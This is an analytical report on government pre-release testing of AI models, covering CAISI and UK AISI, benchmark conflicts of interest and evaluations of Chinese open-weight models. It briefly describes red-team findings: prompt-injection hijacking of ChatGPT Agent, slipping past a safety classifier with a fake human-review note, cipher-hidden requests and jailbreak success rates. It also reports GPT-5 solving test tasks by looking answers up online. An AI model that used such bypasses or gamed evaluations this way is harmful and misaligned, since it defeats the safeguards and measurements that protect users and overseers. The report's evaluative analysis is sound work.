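The best evidence that the tests are worth a company's trouble comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025.

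OpenAI says CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. The testers then combined them with a hijacking attack, in which hidden text tricks an agent into following a stranger's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

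OpenAI let UK AISI attack its safeguards against biological misuse. The testers sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI made changes in response.

Anthropic gave testers from both governments access to its safeguards. The testers found, for instance, that an attacker could get a harmful request past a classifier, a program meant to detect dangerous conversations, by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. They also hid requests in simple ciphers. One method worked on so many kinds of harmful request that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards, because a patch for that method alone would not have stopped similar ones.

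These accounts are convincing because they are specific and slightly embarrassing, but the companies wrote them and chose the cases. A company has much more reason to describe a flaw it fixed in a day than one it chose not to fix. Outsiders cannot calculate how often a test leads to a change without a public list of what the testers reported and what the developers did about it.

CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why its public reports on the safety of AI systems had suddenly ended, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026). By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies don't usually lobby for an inspector they consider a nuisance, but they would also benefit from a weak inspector with a good reputation.

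### What companies fear

An unreleased model without safeguards is one of the worst things an AI company could lose. The model stays on the company's servers if testers connect remotely, but a classified test may require a copy on government machines. Testers also learn how the safeguards work, and Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate reasons to keep some safety details confidential. Testers sometimes leave to work for a rival. CAISI hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, his replacement left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. A company that trusted particular people at CAISI with its secrets may now be dealing with others.

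Companies also worry about delay. Thirty days is about a sixth of the time that a model is usually its developer's newest. The actual delay should be shorter, because a developer can submit a nearly finished model for testing while its own staff prepare the launch. But it could be much longer if the testers find a problem near the end of the 30 days.

AI companies' largest worry is probably that voluntary testing will become a licensing requirement. In May 2026 the White House was considering an order that would have required approval before a model's release. The order President Trump signed in June made participation voluntary, but the White House had already tried to limit a release without a licensing law. Anthropic wanted to give another 70 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit flaws in widely used software. The White House said it opposed this on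 national security grounds and questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, says the institute does not want to mandate requirements for developers. The institute also hopes that the practices it works out with them could later inform formal technical standards. Both statements are probably sincere, but a company's lawyers will know that formal standards can be written into law.

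A company that cooperates may also fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI, for example, would be at a disadvantage if it waited for a test while a competitor released at once, but not if every developer waited. A developer could therefore reasonably refuse a test offered to it alone and welcome the same test for everyone, which is a good reason for CAISI to sign up all the leading companies. That would still leave out foreign developers. DeepLearning.AI argues that compulsory tests before release would slow American companies relative to foreign ones, and might help large developers hold back open-source competitors. A voluntary test is less of a threat to small developers, who can ignore it unless their customers start to insist on it.

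DeepLearning.AI would prefer the free market to produce the tests. Companies already hire private evaluators, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted them. But the Associated Press points out that a company can limit a private evaluator's access or stop using it. Developers are more comfortable with private tests because they have this control, which also makes the results less persuasive to buyers.

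### A testing framework that few people can read

Companies could judge these risks better if they knew the rules. The June order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and arranged to brief companies on 4 August. The White House did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

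Some of the framework's expected terms directly address the companies' fears. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios coverage, mentions terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and protection against insiders who might steal a model. The framework was also expected to specify which "trusted partners" outside the government would get early access to models, a sensitive question if a partner also competes with the developer.

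OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. But they had not seen the details of the final version before the briefing, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. A developer that didn't get an invitation would have to decide whether to take part without knowing what it was agreeing to.

The most closely held parts are the criteria for deciding which models the framework covers and the method for measuring their cyber abilities. Only developers and researchers who need this information can see it. There are decent reasons to keep test questions secret, as NIST does with its face recognition photographs, but they apply less well to the rules. A government can publish what it tests and what score counts as passing without revealing the questions.

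The framework was still unpublished in September, and neither the government nor the companies had to release results or disclose that a test had taken place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. Until the White House does, other governments can't adopt the method or tell whether it is good.

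CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could now soften findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Developers would find a tester that softened bad findings easier to deal with, but its approval wouldn't reassure a sceptical customer in Germany.

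### Who writes the questions?

A company also has to trust whoever wrote the test. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark and the first from its February 2025 research agreement with CAISI. It has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising substances. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the same answer could help someone make a medicine or a poison.

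Scale ran the benchmark on about 30 leading models, which got roughly 50 per cent of the answers right on average. The best got about 67 per cent. The models often rated a question's danger differently from the experts. They also answered most of the questions they had recognised as dual-use. These are Scale's own figures, which it gave to FedScoop for *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

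Answering most dual-use questions isn't necessarily a fault in a model, because chemists routinely ask such questions in their work. It is more worrying that the models were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. High accuracy is also ambiguous, because answers that help chemists could also help someone make poisons. Scale's research lead said the aim was to learn how much a novice gains from a model, but a set of questions can't measure that unless novices take part.

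Scale sells data and testing services to AI developers, and in June 2025 Meta, which makes its own models, bought 49 per cent of the company. Scale knows the questions in a government test and has business ties to companies whose models will take it. Even without a leak, staff who know what the test rewards could write better chemistry training data for a customer, whose model would then score higher than its rivals. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a competitor of Meta's could reasonably ask what prevents it.

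Scale also has an interest in selling more tests. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about. This interest doesn't make the work bad, and CAISI would struggle to find 600 good chemistry questions without outside help. The government chose the subject, and Fenkell says policy decisions should remain with officials. CAISI could reduce the conflict by publishing a list of Scale's relevant customers, having a second supplier write part of the test, and not telling either supplier which questions it selected. Such disclosure would be unusual. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined evaluation reports and found that most omitted the testers' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level of access to the model.

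#### FrontierMath

Epoch AI was late to disclose its financial tie to OpenAI. It released its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, when no model could solve more than about 2 per cent of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

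When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 per cent, well below the score OpenAI had announced. The two results were not directly comparable, because the public model was not the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a somewhat different set of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the questions, but outsiders had to take its word that it had not. They also learned of the arrangement only from a footnote that appeared alongside the announcement of the high score. Epoch later withheld some solutions from OpenAI, so outsiders can compare OpenAI's scores on those problems with its scores on the rest.

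#### Chatbot Arena

Unequal access to testing can also distort a ranking, even when nobody sees the questions in advance. Chatbot Arena, a popular website, ranks models by users' votes. Users type a question, get replies from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4.

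This helps a company even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose there are 27 such versions, and chance in the voting typically shifts each score by about 10 points up or down (a standard error of 10). The highest score will then be about 20 points above the true value, on average. A company that submits only one version gets no such boost on average. Fresh votes after release would gradually correct the error, but only after the company had received press coverage for the inflated score.

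Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 per cent. Developers can use this data to train models for the kinds of questions that voters ask. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer was free to submit more models. Several of the researchers also had a stake in the result, because they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. Even so, simple arithmetic shows that picking the best of many scores tends to inflate the result.

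CAISI would face this problem if it began publishing rankings of models it had first tested privately. NIST already partly addresses it in face recognition by making developers wait 120 days between submissions. Limiting private attempts, or counting every attempt, would give a company some assurance that its rival isn't getting extra tries.

### Practices that companies might accept

Companies may accept a government's method more readily if their own experts helped choose it. One way to find out what experts agree on is a Delphi study, in which they answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. A two-round Delphi study in 2026 included academics, companies, auditors and government bodies, who agreed on 27 evaluation practices.

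*Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic review of evaluation practices. The reviewers were already using this review to gather expert opinion in a Delphi study, probably the same one. Two people worked on each step of the review to limit individual bias. The reviewers warn that they relied on highly cited work and may have missed newer or less prominent ideas, so a questionnaire based on the review could have the same gaps.

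CAISI can build on the 27 agreed practices, because a company would find it hard to call a rule unreasonable after people from its own industry endorsed it. But this kind of study favours practices that no group much minds, such as having evaluators report which version of a model they tested. Developers and auditors have more reason to disagree about how much access outsiders should get and who decides what to publish, and these are the questions most likely to make a government's test fail. Agreement among experts also doesn't show that a practice produces better measurements.

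### Federal purchasing

The US government can also give companies a reason to take its tests by buying from those that do. In March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases and shared services for federal agencies. GSA runs USAi, a platform where federal employees can try AI models and agencies can choose which to adopt. CAISI is to help GSA select and interpret benchmarks, and to test models on the work agencies do. According to GSA, the two will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that agencies will get tools to measure how a system performs after they adopt it.

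For a developer, this could turn added credibility into sales. It could also save work if agencies share results, and GSA says it wants to avoid duplicated effort. But the memorandum doesn't itself require anyone to pass a CAISI test, so it is a much weaker incentive than the rule that federal agencies must buy validated encryption modules.

GSA has separately drafted a contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate the AI systems it buys. The evaluations would cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors the government chooses. Contractors would also have to let agencies use their technology for any lawful government purpose. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* connects this condition to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which ended in a government-wide ban on the company.

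The list of factors matters for CAISI's reputation. A developer can prepare more easily for a test of whether its model leaks data than for a test of "other factors". A foreign ministry has no use for an American administration's view of which opinions a chatbot should avoid. It is unclear whether CAISI's work with GSA will include the ideological tests. GSA didn't tell FedScoop what its scoring rules would be or whether it would publish the assessments. If it does publish them, a company could show the same report to a buyer in Canada or Japan, who could at least see what the Americans had measured.

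## Why would one government trust another government's benchmark?

A ministry that reads an American report on an AI model has to judge whether the testers did the work well and whether they favoured American companies. CAISI's assessments of Chinese models raise both questions more sharply than anything else it has published, because the US government has an obvious interest in how those models perform. But the models are open-weight, so other evaluators can download and test them, and some have done so.

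### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose R1 model became popular worldwide in early 2025. CAISI compared R1 and two newer DeepSeek models, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI used 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built the private ones with universities and federal agencies.

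The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, from CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss (US, open-weight) | Best US model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 36.7 | 42.2 | 66.7 |
| Cybench | Cyber | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 |
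| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 54.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.0 | 85.5 | 90.2 |
| GPQA | Science | 79.3 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.9 | 91.9 |

DeepSeek was almost level on general knowledge and a long way behind on cyber tasks.

CAISI also found in security tests that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions from a hijacker. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over passwords. CAISI then tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

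CAISI measured political content by asking sensitive questions and counting the replies that repeated inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American ones. NIST's announcement gives only this ratio, so the rates could be 4 and 1 per cent or 80 and 20 per cent.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Benchmarks can support the claim of American dominance, at least for the models that CAISI tested, but the warning about foreign AI is advice from a government that wants buyers to choose American products.

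### The later assessments

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published a more restrained report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It covers nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and doesn't test security or political content. CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones that suited DeepSeek. It ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

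CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and about eight months behind the best American ones. The company's own technical report had put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

CAISI also reversed its finding on cost. In 2025 it found that an American model did similar work to DeepSeek's best for 35 per cent less. But V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more.

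#### How CAISI calculates the lag

CAISI first estimates each model's ability with a simpler relative of the mixed model in NIST AI 800-3. It then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. The gap of 460 points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

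10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

On a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 therefore has a 93 per cent chance.

CAISI converts points into months by plotting each model's ability against its release date and finding when the best American model was at V4 Pro's level. That was around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, eight months before V4 Pro came out.

This calculation is more sensitive to the choice of benchmarks than to chance. The American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro is 28 points, or about half a month of progress. But if V4 Pro had scored 100 points higher on another reasonable set of benchmarks, the lag would have been almost two months shorter.

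#### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June. Its performance was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, overall and to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 matched the American models in mathematics but was much weaker on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in a different programming language, where it scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

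CAISI tested security again in this report. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks it tried on GLM-5.2 worked. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open-weight models against an automated system that keeps adapting its attacks, though not as long as closed American models.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 cyber requests that had an openly malicious purpose. But it refused none of CAISI's ten tasks that involved building an attack on a software flaw and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway.

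A foreign buyer can learn much more from this report than from the 2025 announcement. The report separates what the model can do from how easily someone can misuse it, and it includes results favorable to Z.ai.

### Objections and replies

#### The tester's interests

CAISI also has the job of promoting American AI, and its language has sometimes sounded more like promotion than measurement. The 2025 report described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). A tester with this conflict of interest can report every score correctly and still mislead readers, by testing the subjects where its own side is strong or by investigating only the results it dislikes.

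There is some evidence that CAISI doesn't hide findings that are awkward for the American side. NIST reports that CAISI read through records of its cyber tests and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench task by looking up the solution online. It found one such case for OpenAI's o3 and none for DeepSeek's models. The three cases can't explain most of GPT-5's 33.5-point lead over DeepSeek's V3.1, because Cybench has 40 tasks and three false successes could have raised GPT-5's score by at most 7.5 points.

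#### Unpublished questions

Winsome Marketing, a marketing company, complained on its blog that outsiders can't easily reproduce results from private tests and have to accept them on faith. The blog is a weak source, but the problem is serious, and specialists have raised it too.

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, Florian Brand attributed DeepSeek's low overall rating in the V4 Pro report to three benchmarks (Brand and Lambert, 2026). One was PortBench, which nobody outside CAISI can inspect. Another was CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles on which CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the full score statistically. The third was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard.

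CAISI's own figures support him. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and was one point behind on another, yet its overall rating was 199 points lower. CAISI gives all five fields equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning benchmark, so it seems to have counted as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined.

Only PortBench depends entirely on trust in CAISI. CTF-Archive is public, and the ARC Prize Foundation controls the ARC-AGI-2 questions, so outsiders can check both results.

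Evaluators also have a good reason to include private tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared separate sets of public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Contamination could produce this pattern, but so could poor hosting by the outside companies that testers often pay to run open models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on its own cloud servers, which should have avoided the hosting problem.

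Brand also objected that CAISI gives every model the same simple tools, while developers train their models to work in richer programs such as Claude Code. He said such tests make it look impossible for a model to move an application to another programming language, even though someone had recently done this with Bun, a widely used software tool, by changing a million lines of code. The objection applies to the American models' scores too, so it isn't clear that better tools would narrow the gap. Nathan Lambert, his co-author, thinks closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

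#### The choice of comparison models

In 2025, CAISI compared V3.1 mainly with the best American model on each benchmark. That is the right comparison for finding out which country leads. But a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers needs an open-weight model, and gpt-oss was the only American one in the study. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's December report, losing only on the two cyber tests.

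Cost comparisons depend even more on which American model is chosen. The one that did the work for 35 per cent less in 2025 was GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap model, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). For V4 Pro, CAISI published its selection rule, which excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. The rule is clear, but by design it compares DeepSeek with its cheapest serious competitor. UK AISI found that a solved cyber task cost $0.28 with V4 Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5, about 45 times as much.

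CAISI also set up the American models differently for different tests. For its GLM-5.2 report, it measured the leading American models' abilities with the developers' extra safeguards switched off, because refusals would have lowered their scores. It measured their security with those safeguards switched on, as customers get them. Each choice makes sense for its own test, but together they give the American models the better set-up both times, and no ordinary customer can buy a version with both the top scores and the top security.

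#### National values

Winsome Marketing called the count of Communist Party narratives the report's softest finding, because someone has to decide what is propaganda and what is a legitimate political view. It also complained that CAISI had not published its questions or its method. The complaint about the method is too strong, since the full report has a section on it.

Still, whether a reply about a disputed border is misleading depends on which government is judging it, even though a wrong historical date is an error in any country. The score also counts only Chinese talking points by design, so a model that repeated every American or Russian one would score zero.

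A school or newspaper would want to know if a chatbot repeats a government's official positions, and it can ask for a test of other governments' positions too. CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 don't cover this subject, which probably makes them easier to use abroad, since a foreign official can cite the cyber scores without seeming to endorse an American view of Chinese politics.

#### The developers' own figures

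Chinese developers rate their models more highly than CAISI does. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but put it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai's claim is about standard public benchmarks and CAISI's is about a private one, so both could be accurate. Z.ai published no figures on cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards, so a reader who doubts CAISI on those subjects has to look to other evaluators.

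### Do other evaluators find the same?

UK AISI has tested the same two models on its own cyber tasks. It gave them five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also put them in its simulated company networks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the two models four to seven months behind the frontier. In UK AISI's internal tests through most of 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind.

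| Evaluator | Chinese model | Test | Comparable US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
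| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on both UK AISI's own short tasks and CAISI's cyber benchmarks, which draw on challenges from American universities. This agreement is the strongest support that any of CAISI's findings on Chinese models has received.

DeepSeek's results are more mixed than UK AISI's headline suggests. In the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model even when it was released. DeepSeek's lag on that test must therefore be more than seven months, which is closer to CAISI's estimate of eight, although CAISI was measuring general ability. UK AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort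 to elicit their best performance.

Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, combines many benchmarks into one index. It reports that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

#### Why agreement counts for more than reputation

Suppose a respected evaluator gets one report in ten badly wrong. A ministry can judge from the evaluator's reputation how often this happens, but not whether it has happened in a particular report. If a second, equally good evaluator independently tests the same model, both will be badly wrong only about once in a hundred times, and even then their results will agree only if they are wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

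Checking one evaluator's results against another's works only if the two don't share the same faults. If something both evaluators do makes one report in 20 wrong, adding the second can't bring the risk below one in 20. CAISI runs its agents with Inspect, the British software, so a fault there could affect both countries' results. The two governments are also close allies and depend on the same American companies for access to closed models. Epoch is more independent of governments, but it has taken money from OpenAI, and its index shares some public benchmarks with CAISI's.

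A joint report provides less of this protection than two separate ones. Later in July 2026, the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark that measures how far a model gets in turning flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The leading American models averaged 76.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

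The testers could run only some of the tests because of how Moonshot's model was hosted, which left a wide margin of error. Two governments have endorsed these figures, but they shared a set-up, so a mistake in it would not show up as a disagreement between their results. CAISI's own report earlier that month had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench. The joint report's score is only slightly different, but someone who read only that report wouldn't know that the score could vary.

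The most persuasive confirmation would come from an evaluator with the opposite interest. If a Chinese laboratory also measured V4 Pro at about 32 per cent on CTF-Archive, hardly anyone could attribute the score to American bias.

#### Why the figures aren't strictly comparable

Estimates of a four-month lag and an eight-month lag can both be right because the evaluators measure different things. UK AISI covers only cyber tasks, but Epoch's index is general. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch compares open models with closed ones, so an American model could lead Epoch's open group, which excludes closed Chinese models. CAISI also changed its tests between May and July, dropping ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had done badly, and adding ExploitBench. That change may partly explain the two-month difference between its estimates for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

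Evaluators can also define the lag differently. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal web page, measures it from the date a closed model first reached the open model's score on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. By that measure GLM-5.2, which matched GPT-5.4, was only 3.4 months behind. But it scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60, and nobody could know how long an open model would take to make up those nine points.

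Epoch's figures show the same problem within one index. The average gap of 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, yet Epoch gives the lag as four months. Both figures can be right, because other companies also advance the frontier and progress comes in jumps, so a politician could honestly quote either.

The evaluators disagree most about whether the gap is widening. Brand and Lambert read CAISI's chart as showing that it is, and Epoch AI found a slight widening. UK AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed, but warned that open models might not soon match the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the best open model. A government can safely conclude that leading Chinese open-weight models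 trail the best American ones by several months, but it shouldn't base a policy on whether the gap is four months or eight.

### The case for evaluation sovereignty

A ministry that trusts American scores may still want its own tests, argues Deshmukh (2026) of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* defines evaluation sovereignty as the ability of domestic institutions to design, audit and validate benchmarks that reflect local languages, laws, risks and development priorities. A country could meet much of this definition by checking foreign tests rather than replacing them.

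#### Language and culture

CAISI's own work shows why the language of a test matters. For its December 2025 report, CAISI put politically sensitive questions to Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages. The model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. The English score is a valid measure of what English speakers will see, but it misses almost three-quarters of the effect for someone in Taipei or Singapore who writes in Chinese.

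This shows that evaluators have to check each language before they assume that a result carries over. But it is one behaviour of one model, and the developer probably had reasons to treat Chinese differently, so it isn't evidence that mathematics scores change by as much between languages.

Translation solves only part of the problem. Deshmukh cites Indian studies that found stereotypes about caste and religion in language models. Western fairness tests largely miss these stereotypes. Translating a test about prejudice between black and white Americans into Hindi doesn't add questions about caste. Indian researchers would have to write those questions, and people who know the subject would have to judge which answers are offensive.

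Branford and Kraft report that researchers at elite Western institutions wrote most of the popular question-answering benchmarks that one study examined. Developers design their models to do well on the benchmarks that people watch, so they have little reason to work on a country's concerns if no well-known test covers them. A national benchmark would change this only if developers cared about the score, which is more likely for India than for Laos.

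#### Law and dependence

Some tests need different answers in different countries because their laws differ. German law bans the display of Nazi symbols in most contexts, while American law generally protects it. A benchmark for illegal content that marked the same reply about these symbols as correct in both countries would be wrong in one of them.

A country that relies on foreign testers also depends on their priorities. CAISI chooses which models to examine and whether to publish, and it could stop at any time. Foreign testers may have no interest in a model that is popular in only one region. Officials who have never run a test will also struggle to spot a weak one, so a small domestic team is useful even if it writes no benchmarks.

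However, owning a benchmark's questions doesn't give a government access to the models. Deshmukh notes that outside regulators mostly have to rely on third-party audits or on what developers of closed models disclose. An Indian cyber benchmark would let India score the public version of an American model, but it wouldn't persuade the developer to share a version without safeguards, which developers do give CAISI.

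National tests can also be biased. A government that backs a domestic AI company has the same conflict of interest as the United States, so its neighbours would have the same reasons to distrust its results.

### The cost of separate tests

If every country built its own full set of tests, they would repeat an enormous amount of work. India's constitution lists 22 languages. It takes about 720 questions to separate two models' scores of 60 and 65 per cent on different samples, so covering every language would require almost 16,000. Experts would have to check them all and replace them as they leaked. Giving both models the same questions would reduce the number, but experts would still have to do the work in every language.

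The results would also be hard to compare. Deshmukh herself complains of fragmentation, and reports that 63 per cent of the benchmarks companies highlight when they release models are each used by only one developer. Separate benchmarks for each country would make the fragmentation worse. They would also remove the cross-checks that make CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 believable, since two countries can confirm each other's results only if they test roughly the same thing.

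Governments can share tests on some subjects but need separate ones for others. A flaw in the Chrome browser is the same in Nairobi as in Washington, and so is the chemistry of a nerve agent, so a test of these subjects written in one country stays mostly valid in another. These are also the subjects where good questions are hardest to write and where testers most need secret knowledge. Fairness, law, public services and political content vary much more between countries, and local people can write better questions about them than CAISI could.

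Checking a foreign test costs far less than writing one. UK AISI estimates that one long run of GLM-5.2 in its simulated network costs about $46 at advertised prices, so the ten runs it averages would cost about $460. A small country would still need the test files and a few people able to run them, but not a laboratory the size of CAISI. It could rerun a sample of American or British tests on open-weight models, publish any differences, and spend the rest of its budget on questions in its own languages. Some members of the Network have begun to work on such questions together.

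## What have governments agreed on by testing together?

The Network has run three joint tests of AI models since 2024. Members learned little about the models from these tests but a good deal about testing, starting with how easily competent teams can get different scores from the same model. They have since agreed on some ways to avoid these differences and published them in July 2026 in a guide based heavily on an American draft.

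### The Network

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, announced the Network in Seoul in May 2024, and members first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as the first chair. The U.S. Department of Commerce hoped members would harmonise their approaches, duplicate less work and avoid a "patchwork of global governance". The members' four priorities were safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting the results, and sharing information with more countries.

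The nine countries and the EU that founded the Network are still its only members. China is not a member, although it attended the 2023 safety summit in Britain, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out. No Chinese laboratory takes part in the joint tests, which limits how much distrust the Network can remove.

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. In December 2025 it adopted a new name without the word "safety", and members now describe their work as strengthening the science of evaluation. The UK is coordinating the Network in 2026.

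### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute), UK AISI and Singapore's institute tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They wanted to compare their testing methods rather than measure the model's ability, so they used public benchmarks that were probably saturated. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text doesn't answer, to see whether a model makes up an answer. The table shows the scores from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

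| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, at first (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after corrections (% correct) | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
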